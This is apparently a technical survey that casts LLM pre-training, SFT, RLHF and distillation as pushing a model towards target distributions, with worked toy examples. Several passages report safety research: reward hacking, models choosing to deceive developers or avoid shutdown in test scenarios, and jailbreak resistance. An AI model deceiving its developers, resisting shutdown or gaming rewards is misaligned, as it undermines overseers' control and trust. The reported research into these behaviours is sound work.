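# A unified formal framework for the training stages of large language models: pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

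## The training stages and the notation that covers them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to any piece of text. It generates text by sampling from those probabilities, which developers change by training the model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large quantities of ordinary text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a scoring model to human judgements, then adjust the language model until its answers score well.

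These stages look like different kinds of learning, and much of the literature treats them that way. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the stages after pre-training, argues that researchers still sort methods by historical label, which hides what the methods share. A unified formal framework is meant to show what they share. It treats each stage as pushing the model's probabilities towards a target distribution, and the stages differ mainly in what the target is and how the push works. Two versions of this framework were published in October 2026, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

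### Text as a probability distribution

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The text it receives is the prompt, $x$, and the text it produces is the response, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. At each position the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the probability of the whole response is the product:

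$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (billions of them in a large model). The factor for position $t$ depends on the prompt and all the earlier tokens, written $y_{<t}$. The formula gives the model distribution, which reinforcement learning calls the policy because that field describes an agent choosing actions. Zhao and colleagues treat the text so far as the agent's state and the next token as its action. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the coarser convention usual in RLHF, where the whole response counts as one action and earns one reward. The formula is the same under both conventions.

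A real prompt has far too many possible responses to list, so this example uses a prompt with only four. The base model, which is the model after pre-training, gives them the probabilities below. A correct response receives a reward of 1, and ten people have each written one demonstration of how to answer.

| Reply | Base model's probability | Reward | Demonstrations out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
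| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The base model earns the reward with probability 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. The demonstrators earned it with probability 0.9, since seven of them wrote B, two wrote C, and one wrote A, which earns nothing. The demonstrations therefore differ from the reward in two ways. They include A, and they favor B over C even though both earn the same reward.

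Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the model improves. The usual one for text is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the training text:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\mu$ the distribution of responses in the data. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps,

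$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla L(\theta_k)$$

where the gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice each step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples.

To say how far the model is from a target, one uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It has two directions, and they give different answers:

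$$\text{forward:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x) \log \frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

$$\text{reverse:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

The forward KL averages over the target, so it is large when the model gives too little probability to replies that are common under the target. The reverse KL averages over the model, so it is large when the model gives too much probability to replies that are rare or absent under the target. If the ten demonstrations are the target, with probabilities 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, the forward KL is 0.49 (with natural logarithms), mostly because the demonstrators wrote B 70% of the time and the model gives it only 30%. The reverse KL is infinite, because the model writes D 5% of the time and the demonstrators never did. D affects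 the forward KL only by taking probability away from the other replies.

For a fixed target, the cross-entropy loss and the forward KL differ by a term that does not depend on $\theta$. A stage that trains on cross-entropy therefore minimises a forward KL.

### What goes into each stage and what comes out

Pre-training starts from random parameters and a very large corpus, mostly web text, and yields the base model. The prompt is empty and every token counts towards the loss. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report pre-training models with fully public data and code on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The initial run for their larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, covered 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 per parameter. A well-known estimate puts the most efficient use of training compute closer to 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning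 Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), developers go far past that because the extra training produces a model that is cheaper to run.

Midtraining comes next. It keeps the empty prompt and the next-token loss but moves to curated text with more code, mathematics and worked reasoning. *ReMiT* (2026) associates it with both better data and a learning rate that falls quickly to near zero. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, observe that the term had no standard definition and define it as an intermediate phase, usually shorter than pre-training and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialised data with general data. Without general data, this phase is called continued pre-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens and deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces, so midtraining and SFT already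 overlap in their data. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents followed, to teach the model to handle long inputs.

Each SFT example pairs a prompt with a demonstrated response. The loss is the same cross-entropy, except that prompt tokens carry zero weight, so the model learns only to produce the response given the prompt. People write some of the demonstrations, but other language models now generate many of them. The resulting model answers in the expected format.

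Reward modelling trains a second network on comparisons, in which a person sees two or more responses to one prompt and says which is better. The trained network is a function $r(x, y)$ that scores any response, fitted so that the preferred responses tend to score higher. This step does not change the language model. Some pipelines skip it. For example, Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

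Reinforcement learning takes prompts without responses. The current model writes its own, something scores them, and a gradient step makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from the reward model, and then the stage is RLHF. It may also come from a check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a run of software tests, and then the field speaks of a verifiable reward. In RLHF, developers normally subtract a penalty for departing from a fixed earlier model, the reference model, and maximise

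$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the model in place.

The stages take very different amounts of time. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took Ettinger and colleagues about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Pre-training, midtraining and the long-document phase took about 47 of those days. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together took about nine, including several runs of each stage with different settings.

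### Three steps in 2022, eight in 2026

The standard account of post-training goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its model GPT-3 and which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They argued that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. First, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the pairwise comparisons in each ranking (36 for a ranking of nine). Last, they trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, using the reward model's scores as the reward and a KL penalty to keep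 the model close to the SFT model.

Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3. However, the reinforcement learning step made the model worse on some public benchmarks. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) added the pre-training loss to the reinforcement learning objective, so one stage of the three-step recipe trained on two sources at once.

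Lambert traces how training recipes have grown since InstructGPT. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, ended with a small reinforcement learning run on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, from 2025, alternated SFT and reinforcement learning twice. For several 2026 models, developers trained a set of specialists, in some cases more than ten, and then merged them by distillation, in which one model learns to match the output probabilities of others.

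*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from Amazon, is a useful modern counterpart to InstructGPT because it documents nearly everything. Training starts from a public base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. It then runs through eight stages in series, each starting from the checkpoint (the saved parameters) that the previous one left.

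| Stage | Training material | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. SFT | 9.01 million examples from public datasets | The demonstrated responses |
| 2. Reasoning RL | About 121,000 mathematics, science and puzzle prompts | Answer matching and puzzle checkers |
| 3. Coding RL | 29,405 programming problems | Tests run on the code |
| 4. Instruction-following RL | 14,000 single prompts and 13,000 conversations | Python checks, plus a judge model where no program can check |
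| 5. General agent | About 2,000 tool-use tasks | A check of the final state of a database |
| 6. Coding agent | About 4,000 terminal and software tasks | The task's own tests |
| 7. Search agent | About 2,200 research questions | A judge model, with partial credit |
| 8. RLHF | 75,815 prompts | An openly available reward model and a length penalty |

The order is meant to limit reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not want. Rewards that are hard to hack come early, and the learned reward model comes last, so that the model being trained spends the least time under pressure to exploit it. Instruction following is the exception, because it relies partly on a judge model but still runs fourth. The argument is that the task is close to what the model already does, which leaves little room to game the judge. Chang and colleagues report that this order worked but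 do not claim that it is the best one.

The meaning of "RLHF" has also shifted. InstructGPT used human feedback from contractors hired for the project. Rufus-Air used no new human judgements, and the feedback in its last stage comes from a reward model that another group had trained and released.

### Six things that specify a stage

Seven of the eight Rufus-Air stages are reinforcement learning, and what mostly separates them is which prompts they use and what scores the responses. That suggests describing a stage by the choices it makes instead of by its name. Six choices are enough for present purposes:

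- a prompt distribution $\rho$;
- a target distribution $\mu$, or a feedback signal $r$ from which a target follows;
- a divergence between the target and the model;
- a source of samples, which may be a fixed dataset (static data) or the model itself (on-policy data);
- a starting point, usually the parameters that the last stage left;
- a stopping rule.

The parts of this notation come from different papers. Song and colleagues specify each data source by its prompts and its target. Huang and colleagues add the divergence and ask whether the target changes with the model. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods mainly by the source of samples. Liu and colleagues write training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and objective, and each starting from the previous phase's parameters.

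| Stage | Prompts | Target or feedback | Divergence | Samples from | Starts from | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Empty | General text | Forward KL | Static corpus | Random parameters | The token budget runs out |
| Midtraining | Empty | Curated text mixed with general text | Forward KL | Static corpus | Pre-trained model | The token budget runs out |
| SFT | Instructions | Demonstrated responses | Forward KL | Static demonstrations | Base model after midtraining | Held-out scores level off |
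| Reward modelling | Prompts with competing responses | Human choices between the responses | Forward KL, over the choice | Static comparisons | SFT model with a score as output | Accuracy on held-out comparisons levels off |
| RLHF | Prompts alone | Learned reward and reference model | Reverse KL | Current model | SFT model or a later checkpoint | A step budget runs out or a held-out score peaks |
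| RL with a verifiable reward | Prompts with checkable answers | Successful responses of the current model | Forward KL, approximately | Current model | SFT model or a later checkpoint | A step budget runs out or a held-out score peaks |

The two reinforcement learning rows need explanation because a reward is not a distribution. In the toy case, any mixture of B and C earns the maximum expected reward of 1, so the reward alone does not determine a single target distribution. With the KL penalty of RLHF, the reward and reference model together define one target, and maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL to that target. With a verifiable reward of 0 or 1 and no penalty, both Huang and colleagues and Song and colleagues use the success-conditioned distribution, which is the model's own responses restricted to those that earn the reward. For the base model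 above, that distribution gives B probability 2/3 and C probability 1/3. This target changes whenever the model does, unlike the target in any higher row of the table.

The divergence and the source of samples are separate choices, even though the forward KL averages over the target and the reverse KL over the model. In the last row, the divergence is forward, but the target consists of the model's own successes, so the samples come from the model. The samples can also come from an older copy of the model or from a different model, and the target then consists of that model's successes.

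The two recipes suggest that a formal treatment should include the stopping rule, though most leave it out. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, as measured by held-out loss. They trained for 16 passes anyway because the later checkpoints scored better with the reward model and with human raters. Rufus-Air's training loss fell from 0.42 at the end of the first pass to 0.34 at the end of the third, but its benchmark scores stopped improving within the first. The team carried forward a checkpoint from the second pass. Neither team used the loss to decide when to stop, so the objective alone would not identify the resulting model.

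One benefit of the common form is that it makes objectives comparable. In distillation, for example, a student model can learn from text that its teacher wrote, or it can write the text itself and be corrected using the teacher's probabilities. In the six-part description, both methods have the same target, the teacher's distribution. The second method, on-policy distillation, sounds closer to reinforcement learning, but it differs from the first in using a reverse KL instead of a forward one and in sampling from the student instead of the teacher. Objectives can also be translated between SFT and reinforcement learning in both directions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite SFT as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward, while Song and colleagues turn reinforcement learning into likelihood fitting. That both translations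 work is some evidence that the choice between the two formulations is a matter of convenience.

The form also helps to separate the effect of data from that of the algorithm. A clean experiment changes one entry and holds the others fixed. Liu and colleagues did this for midtraining, varying the data mixture while keeping the model family and fine-tuning procedure fixed. In a one-billion-parameter model, mixing in code lowered the loss after fine-tuning on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, while mixing in general instructions did not change it. Comparisons between finished models rarely separate effects in this way. Rufus-Air beats the official post-trained version of the same base model on all but one of the reported benchmarks, but the prompts, feedback and order all differ, so the result does not show which of them mattered. Conventional pipelines also change several entries at every boundary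 between stages. The form does not require this, and a developer can also mix several sources in the same updates.

The target and the source of samples also affect the model's behaviour. The target determines whom or what the model learns to resemble. For InstructGPT, this was the taste of some 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, which Ouyang and colleagues distinguish from human values in general. The source of samples determines what the model can learn from. Reinforcement learning on the toy prompt would sample reply C about once in seven tries and could reinforce it. If the base model gave C a probability of one in a million, the same training would almost never sample it, whereas a single demonstration would show it to the model immediately.

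## Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning as maximum likelihood on different data

Pre-training, midtraining and SFT all minimise the cross-entropy loss. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, because it means choosing the parameters that make the training text most probable. The probability of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of its examples. Taking the negative logarithm turns that product into a sum, and dividing by the number of examples gives the cross-entropy.

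### Why cross-entropy and forward KL have the same gradient

For a single prompt $x$, the logarithm of the ratio in the forward KL splits into two sums:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x) \log \mu(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_y \mu(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second term, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy. The first is the negative of the data's entropy, $H(\mu) = -\sum_y \mu(y \mid x) \log \mu(y \mid x)$, which measures how varied the responses are. Moving it to the other side gives

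$$\underbrace{-\sum_y \mu(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}_{\text{cross-entropy}} = \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + H(\mu)$$

The entropy does not depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero. The cross-entropy and the forward KL therefore have the same gradient, $-\sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so gradient descent takes the same steps on either.

In the example with four replies, the base model's cross-entropy on the demonstrations is $-(0.1 \log 0.50 + 0.7 \log 0.30 + 0.2 \log 0.15) = 1.292$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), with one term each for A, B and C. The entropy of the demonstrations is 0.802 nats, and the remaining 0.490 is the forward KL. Training can remove the 0.490 but not the 0.802, which comes from the variety in the demonstrations. Because this entropy differs between datasets, raw losses on different datasets are hard to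 compare. A model may have a lower loss on code than on fiction simply because code is more predictable.

SFT averages the same identity over prompts, as Huang and colleagues write it:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big] + H(Y \mid X)$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy of the responses once the prompt is known.

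The KL is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the SFT optimum is a model that gives each answer to a prompt as often as the demonstrations do. On the toy prompt, it writes A 10% of the time, B 70%, C 20% and D never. It also copies the demonstrators' mistake, because the loss does not measure correctness.

In real datasets, most SFT prompts come with only one response. The observed distribution for such a prompt puts all its probability on that response and has zero entropy, so a model at the exact optimum always outputs the training response to that prompt. Developers want the model to match the wider distribution that the demonstrators drew from, but they only have samples from it. This is one reason they stop training before the optimum and check the loss on held-out text.

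### From whole responses to weighted tokens

A training program works on tokens, one position at a time. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss on a response splits into one loss per token:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The token losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to 1.02, the negative logarithm of the response's probability of 0.36. Each loss is conditioned on the earlier tokens in the demonstration, even if the model would have written different ones.

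By the same rule, the log-likelihood of a prompt $x$ and response $y$ together is $\log \pi_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The forward KL splits in the same way, into a part for the prompts and a part for the responses given the prompts. When SFT drops the prompt tokens from the loss, it removes the first part.

Song and colleagues implement this with a weight for every token. If $z$ is the full sequence, prompt included, the loss on a batch is

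$$\hat{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T_B} \sum_{(z, w)} \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \log \pi_\theta(z_\ell \mid z_{<\ell})$$

where $T_B$ is the number of non-prompt tokens in the batch. Pre-training sets every weight to 1. SFT sets the weights to 0 on the prompt and 1 on the response. A token with zero weight still serves as context for later tokens, but the model receives no push to produce it.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) also used zero weights, in this case to keep a model from learning medicine, which stood in for more dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked the medical tokens in a corpus of educational web pages. One version gave those tokens zero weight, and another also replaced them with a placeholder in the model's input. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the version with placeholders left the model about as good at predicting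 medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in compute. Medical terms often appear in otherwise unrelated documents, so filtering by document either misses them or removes a lot of harmless text.

### What differs when the loss is the same

Two stages that share a loss can still differ in their data, the number of passes over it, the learning rate and the starting point. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then reset the learning rate and trained on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For SFT, they made two passes over 2.15 million conversations and some test-style questions, about four billion tokens altogether. The learning rate also changes within a stage.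 In *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), it rises to a peak of 0.00061 over the first 2,285 steps of pre-training and falls over the last 15% of the run.

The objective does not include the starting point, so a run that reached the optimum would reach the same target from any start. Fine-tuning runs are short, though, so where they end depends on where they start. In the toy case, suppose the model has one adjustable score per reply and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is then the model's probability minus the target probability. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives the following results for the base model and for a model that starts with equal probabilities.

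| Reply | Target | Base model, before and after | Equal start, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.34 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.25 → 0.38 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.23 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.25 → 0.19 |

The step lowers the base model's loss from 1.292 to 1.029. Both models have moved towards the same target, but one still writes D about four times as often as the other. More steps would narrow the gap, though only slowly for D, because training pushes down a reply that the demonstrators never wrote in proportion to the probability it still has. The loss has no term for prompts missing from the SFT data, so the model's behaviour on them depends on its starting parameters and on the side effects of training on other prompts.

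Researchers at the data-curation company DatologyAI measured how the starting point affects fine-tuning in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). They fine-tuned one-billion-parameter models on specialised collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. For some models, the same collection had also made up a small share of the 200 billion pre-training tokens, while the others had been pre-trained only on general text. Including the collection in pre-training lowered the loss on held-out specialist text after fine-tuning by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for proofs and 2.0% for music. The improvement on proofs was enough for the one-billion-parameter model to beat a three-billion-parameter model pre-trained only on general text.

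The models with early exposure had also made more passes over the collection. However, more passes during fine-tuning would not have closed the gap, because the researchers already kept each model's best checkpoint, and the held-out loss began to rise after about five passes. When the collection made up 5% of the pre-training data, the model made about 33 passes over it, with far less damage. The researchers' explanation is that the general text in each batch keeps the model from memorising the specialist text. The number of passes a model can make over a dataset before overfitting therefore depends on what else is in the batch.

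### Distillation: a teacher model supplies the target

Nothing in the derivation requires the target to come from people. In distillation, a teacher model $\pi_T$ takes the place of the data, and the student minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\right] + H(\pi_T)$$

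where $H(\pi_T)$ is the average entropy of the teacher's responses. SFT on text that another model wrote is exactly this, whether or not anyone calls it distillation.

A teacher model can provide its probability for every possible next token, which human demonstrators cannot. If the teacher writes D 5% of the time, a sample of ten replies contains no D in about 60% of cases, and the student then has no data from which to learn D. The teacher's probabilities show the 5% directly. They also remove some noise from training. Huang and colleagues prove that when the student already equals the teacher, the gradient from sampled text is zero on average but generally not for any particular sample. If the sample is B, for example, the step makes B more probable, although no change was needed. With the teacher's full probabilities, the gradient is exactly zero. However, the student's developer needs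 access to those probabilities and, in the simplest case, the two models must share a vocabulary.

The teacher can also have information that the student lacks. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) gave a larger model a written constitution (a list of values and rules) and had it answer 300,000 user prompts following it. They then fine-tuned their own models on the prompts and answers. The target was the teacher's distribution given both the prompt and the constitution, but the student received only the prompt. Minimising the forward KL therefore trains the student to behave as if it had also received the constitution.

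### Preference scores in pre-training: the 2023 comparison

Language model training usually introduces human preferences only after pre-training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked whether to introduce them earlier. They trained small models (124 million parameters, 3.32 billion tokens) on three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as names and email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. Classifiers and rules, rather than people, scored every sentence or line of the training data. The researchers compared standard pre-training with five ways of using these scores.

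Three of the five fit directly into the likelihood framework. The table shows them applied to the ten toy demonstrations, with the reward as the score.

| Method | Change to the likelihood fit | Optimum on the toy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | A 0.10, B 0.70, C 0.20 |
| Filtering | Weight 0 for low-scoring text | B 0.78, C 0.22 |
| Conditional training | A label, "good" or "bad", precedes the text | After "good": B 0.78, C 0.22. After "bad": A 1.00 |
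| Reward-weighted regression | Weight $\exp(R/\beta)$, here with $\beta = 1$ | A 0.04, B 0.75, C 0.21 |

The fourth method, advantage-weighted regression, subtracts an estimate of the expected score before computing the weight. The fifth, unlikelihood training, directly lowers the probability of bad tokens through a term $\log(1 - \pi_\theta)$. No choice of non-negative weights reproduces that term, so this method is not a form of maximum likelihood.

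Conditional training performed best overall. It reduced the average toxicity score of the model's samples to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with standard training. Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by the KL divergence from GPT-3, and conditional training was the only method on the frontier between ability and good behaviour in all three tasks. Filtering produced the best-styled code but reduced ability the most on two of the tasks. The two reward-weighted methods improved behaviour only slightly. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but poorly on the other two tasks.

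According to the table, filtering and conditional training have the same optimum when the label is "good", so the optimum cannot explain why they performed differently. Korbak and colleagues attribute the difference to the text that filtering discards. A conditionally trained model also learns grammar, facts and context from the bad examples, and the label keeps it from imitating them.

The study also compared using feedback throughout pre-training with introducing it later. On personal information, conditional training throughout gave a score of 0.0013. Standard pre-training followed by fine-tuning with feedback gave 0.0018 when the feedback covered the second half of the tokens, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. The model trained with feedback throughout was also harder to attack. An automated search for harmful prompts needed ten rounds to have the same effect on it as one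 round had on the fine-tuned model. None of the methods made a model fully resistant. The models were also very small even for 2023, so it remained unclear whether the result would hold for larger ones.

### What work since 2025 has added

Later work has used labels for more than avoiding bad text. Cui and colleagues had a language model grade documents on a five-level quality scale, then put each grade at the front of its document. When they trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch with grades on the mathematics and code, its average benchmark score rose from 43.1 to 48.7. In further pre-training, the method reached the same scores with up to 2.8 times less compute, including the compute used for grading. In SFT it added only one or two points, probably because SFT data is already selected for quality and so varies less.

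Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, replaced the two labels with 844 features describing the next stretch of text, and fed them to the model through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. They use the entropy term to explain why a model learns to use such labels. The lowest loss a model can reach is the entropy of the text given the information available to the model, and a label lowers that entropy. In the toy case, labelling whether a reply is good lowers the minimum loss from 0.802 to 0.477, a reduction of 0.325 that a model cannot achieve if it ignores the label. The paper's three-billion-parameter model followed its control signals more strongly than comparable open models followed prompts, and it held up better against attempts to override them.

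Filtering has had mixed results. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, gave them ordinary safety training and then fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems. Afterwards, the model pre-trained on raw web data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while a model pre-trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%. Adding text that presented harmful subjects in a better form helped. Rewriting harmful pages with explanations and context lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral education lowered it to 20.0%. The rate fell to about 8% when the team also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages and, at inference, discarded continuations likely to lead to the tag. When they introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.

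This is consistent with the medical experiment, which showed that filtering can stop a model from acquiring knowledge. Rathi and Radford even found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily. But refusing harmful requests of every kind is a behaviour rather than knowledge, and Maini and colleagues argue that a model needs some exposure to harmful material to learn it. Developers still filter for other reasons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from its pre-training corpus and left filters tailored to individual harms for later.

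Tice and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in what models learn from text about AI. They gave base models scenarios with a choice between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the model's developers or avoiding shutdown. The standard model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the corpus lowered this to 31%, while adding synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the tokens, lowered it to 9%. The researchers had written these documents around the test scenarios, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on scenarios that the documents didn't cover. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the standard model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the synthetic documents.

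The best time to introduce the data is less clear. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the data of Maini and colleagues after 0%, 20% or 60% of pre-training. The later starts usually gave the safest models with ordinary sampling, but starting at 0% was best with the search that avoids the warning tag. Starting earlier also meant using more safety data in total, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

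Minder and colleagues isolated the effect of timing by training two models on exactly the same weighted tokens. For the first, they inserted short first-person reflections on the constitution into about 10% of the pre-training documents. For the second, they added the same reflections only at the end of pre-training and gave the surrounding documents zero weight. Early reflections led to better adherence to the constitution and fewer misaligned choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The advantage on the dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 in one with 3 billion parameters and five times the data. Late reflections worked at least as well for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Tice and colleagues also got most of their benefit from late data. The misalignment rate after post-training was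 15.2% when the documents appeared only in the last 1% of base-model training and 13.2% when they appeared throughout. Their documents closely resembled the test, which may be why late exposure was enough.

How long such effects last depends on the data that follows. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. Both motives fit those examples equally well, so the earlier training determined which one the model acted on. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour profit, that figure dropped to 13%, although in conversation the model still endorsed the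 charter about as often as before.

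## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as approximation of a target distribution

In RLHF, the reward and the reference model together define the target distribution through the KL penalty, whereas in SFT the data provide it. The derivation of the RLHF target takes the reward as given, whether it is computed by a check or a learned reward model. The prompt $x$ is fixed throughout the derivation, so the formulas omit it.

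### What happens without the penalty

Without the penalty, the objective is the expected reward, $\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$. Moving probability from any response to a better one always raises this sum, so if one response has the highest reward, the optimal model always writes it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Neither better exploration nor a more accurate reward would prevent it, because collapse is optimal even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Researchers had already seen text become less fluent and less varied under pure reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

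Rewards of 0 or 1 create ties, so every mixture of B and C is optimal on the toy prompt. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the objective is flat over this infinite set of optima. It therefore allows collapse but doesn't require it, and the result depends on the starting point and the algorithm.

### Deriving the target

With the penalty, the objective for a model distribution $\pi$ is

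$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the reward:

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z_\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z_\beta = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z_\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the tilted distribution, since the reward tilts the reference model towards high-scoring responses. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

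$$r(y) = \beta \log p_\beta(y) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \beta \log Z_\beta$$

When this expression replaces $r(y)$ in the objective, the two terms in $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z_\beta - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_\beta)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $p_\beta$ is the unique maximiser. If the model cannot represent $p_\beta$ exactly, maximising the objective still minimises the reverse KL to it. This parallels SFT, where the cross-entropy equals a forward KL plus a constant.

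In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, the reward multiplies the probabilities of B and C by $e \approx 2.718$ and leaves those of A and D unchanged. The products are 0.500, 0.815, 0.408 and 0.050, which sum to 1.773. Dividing by that sum gives the target in the second row below. The table also gives the objective's value for several other distributions.

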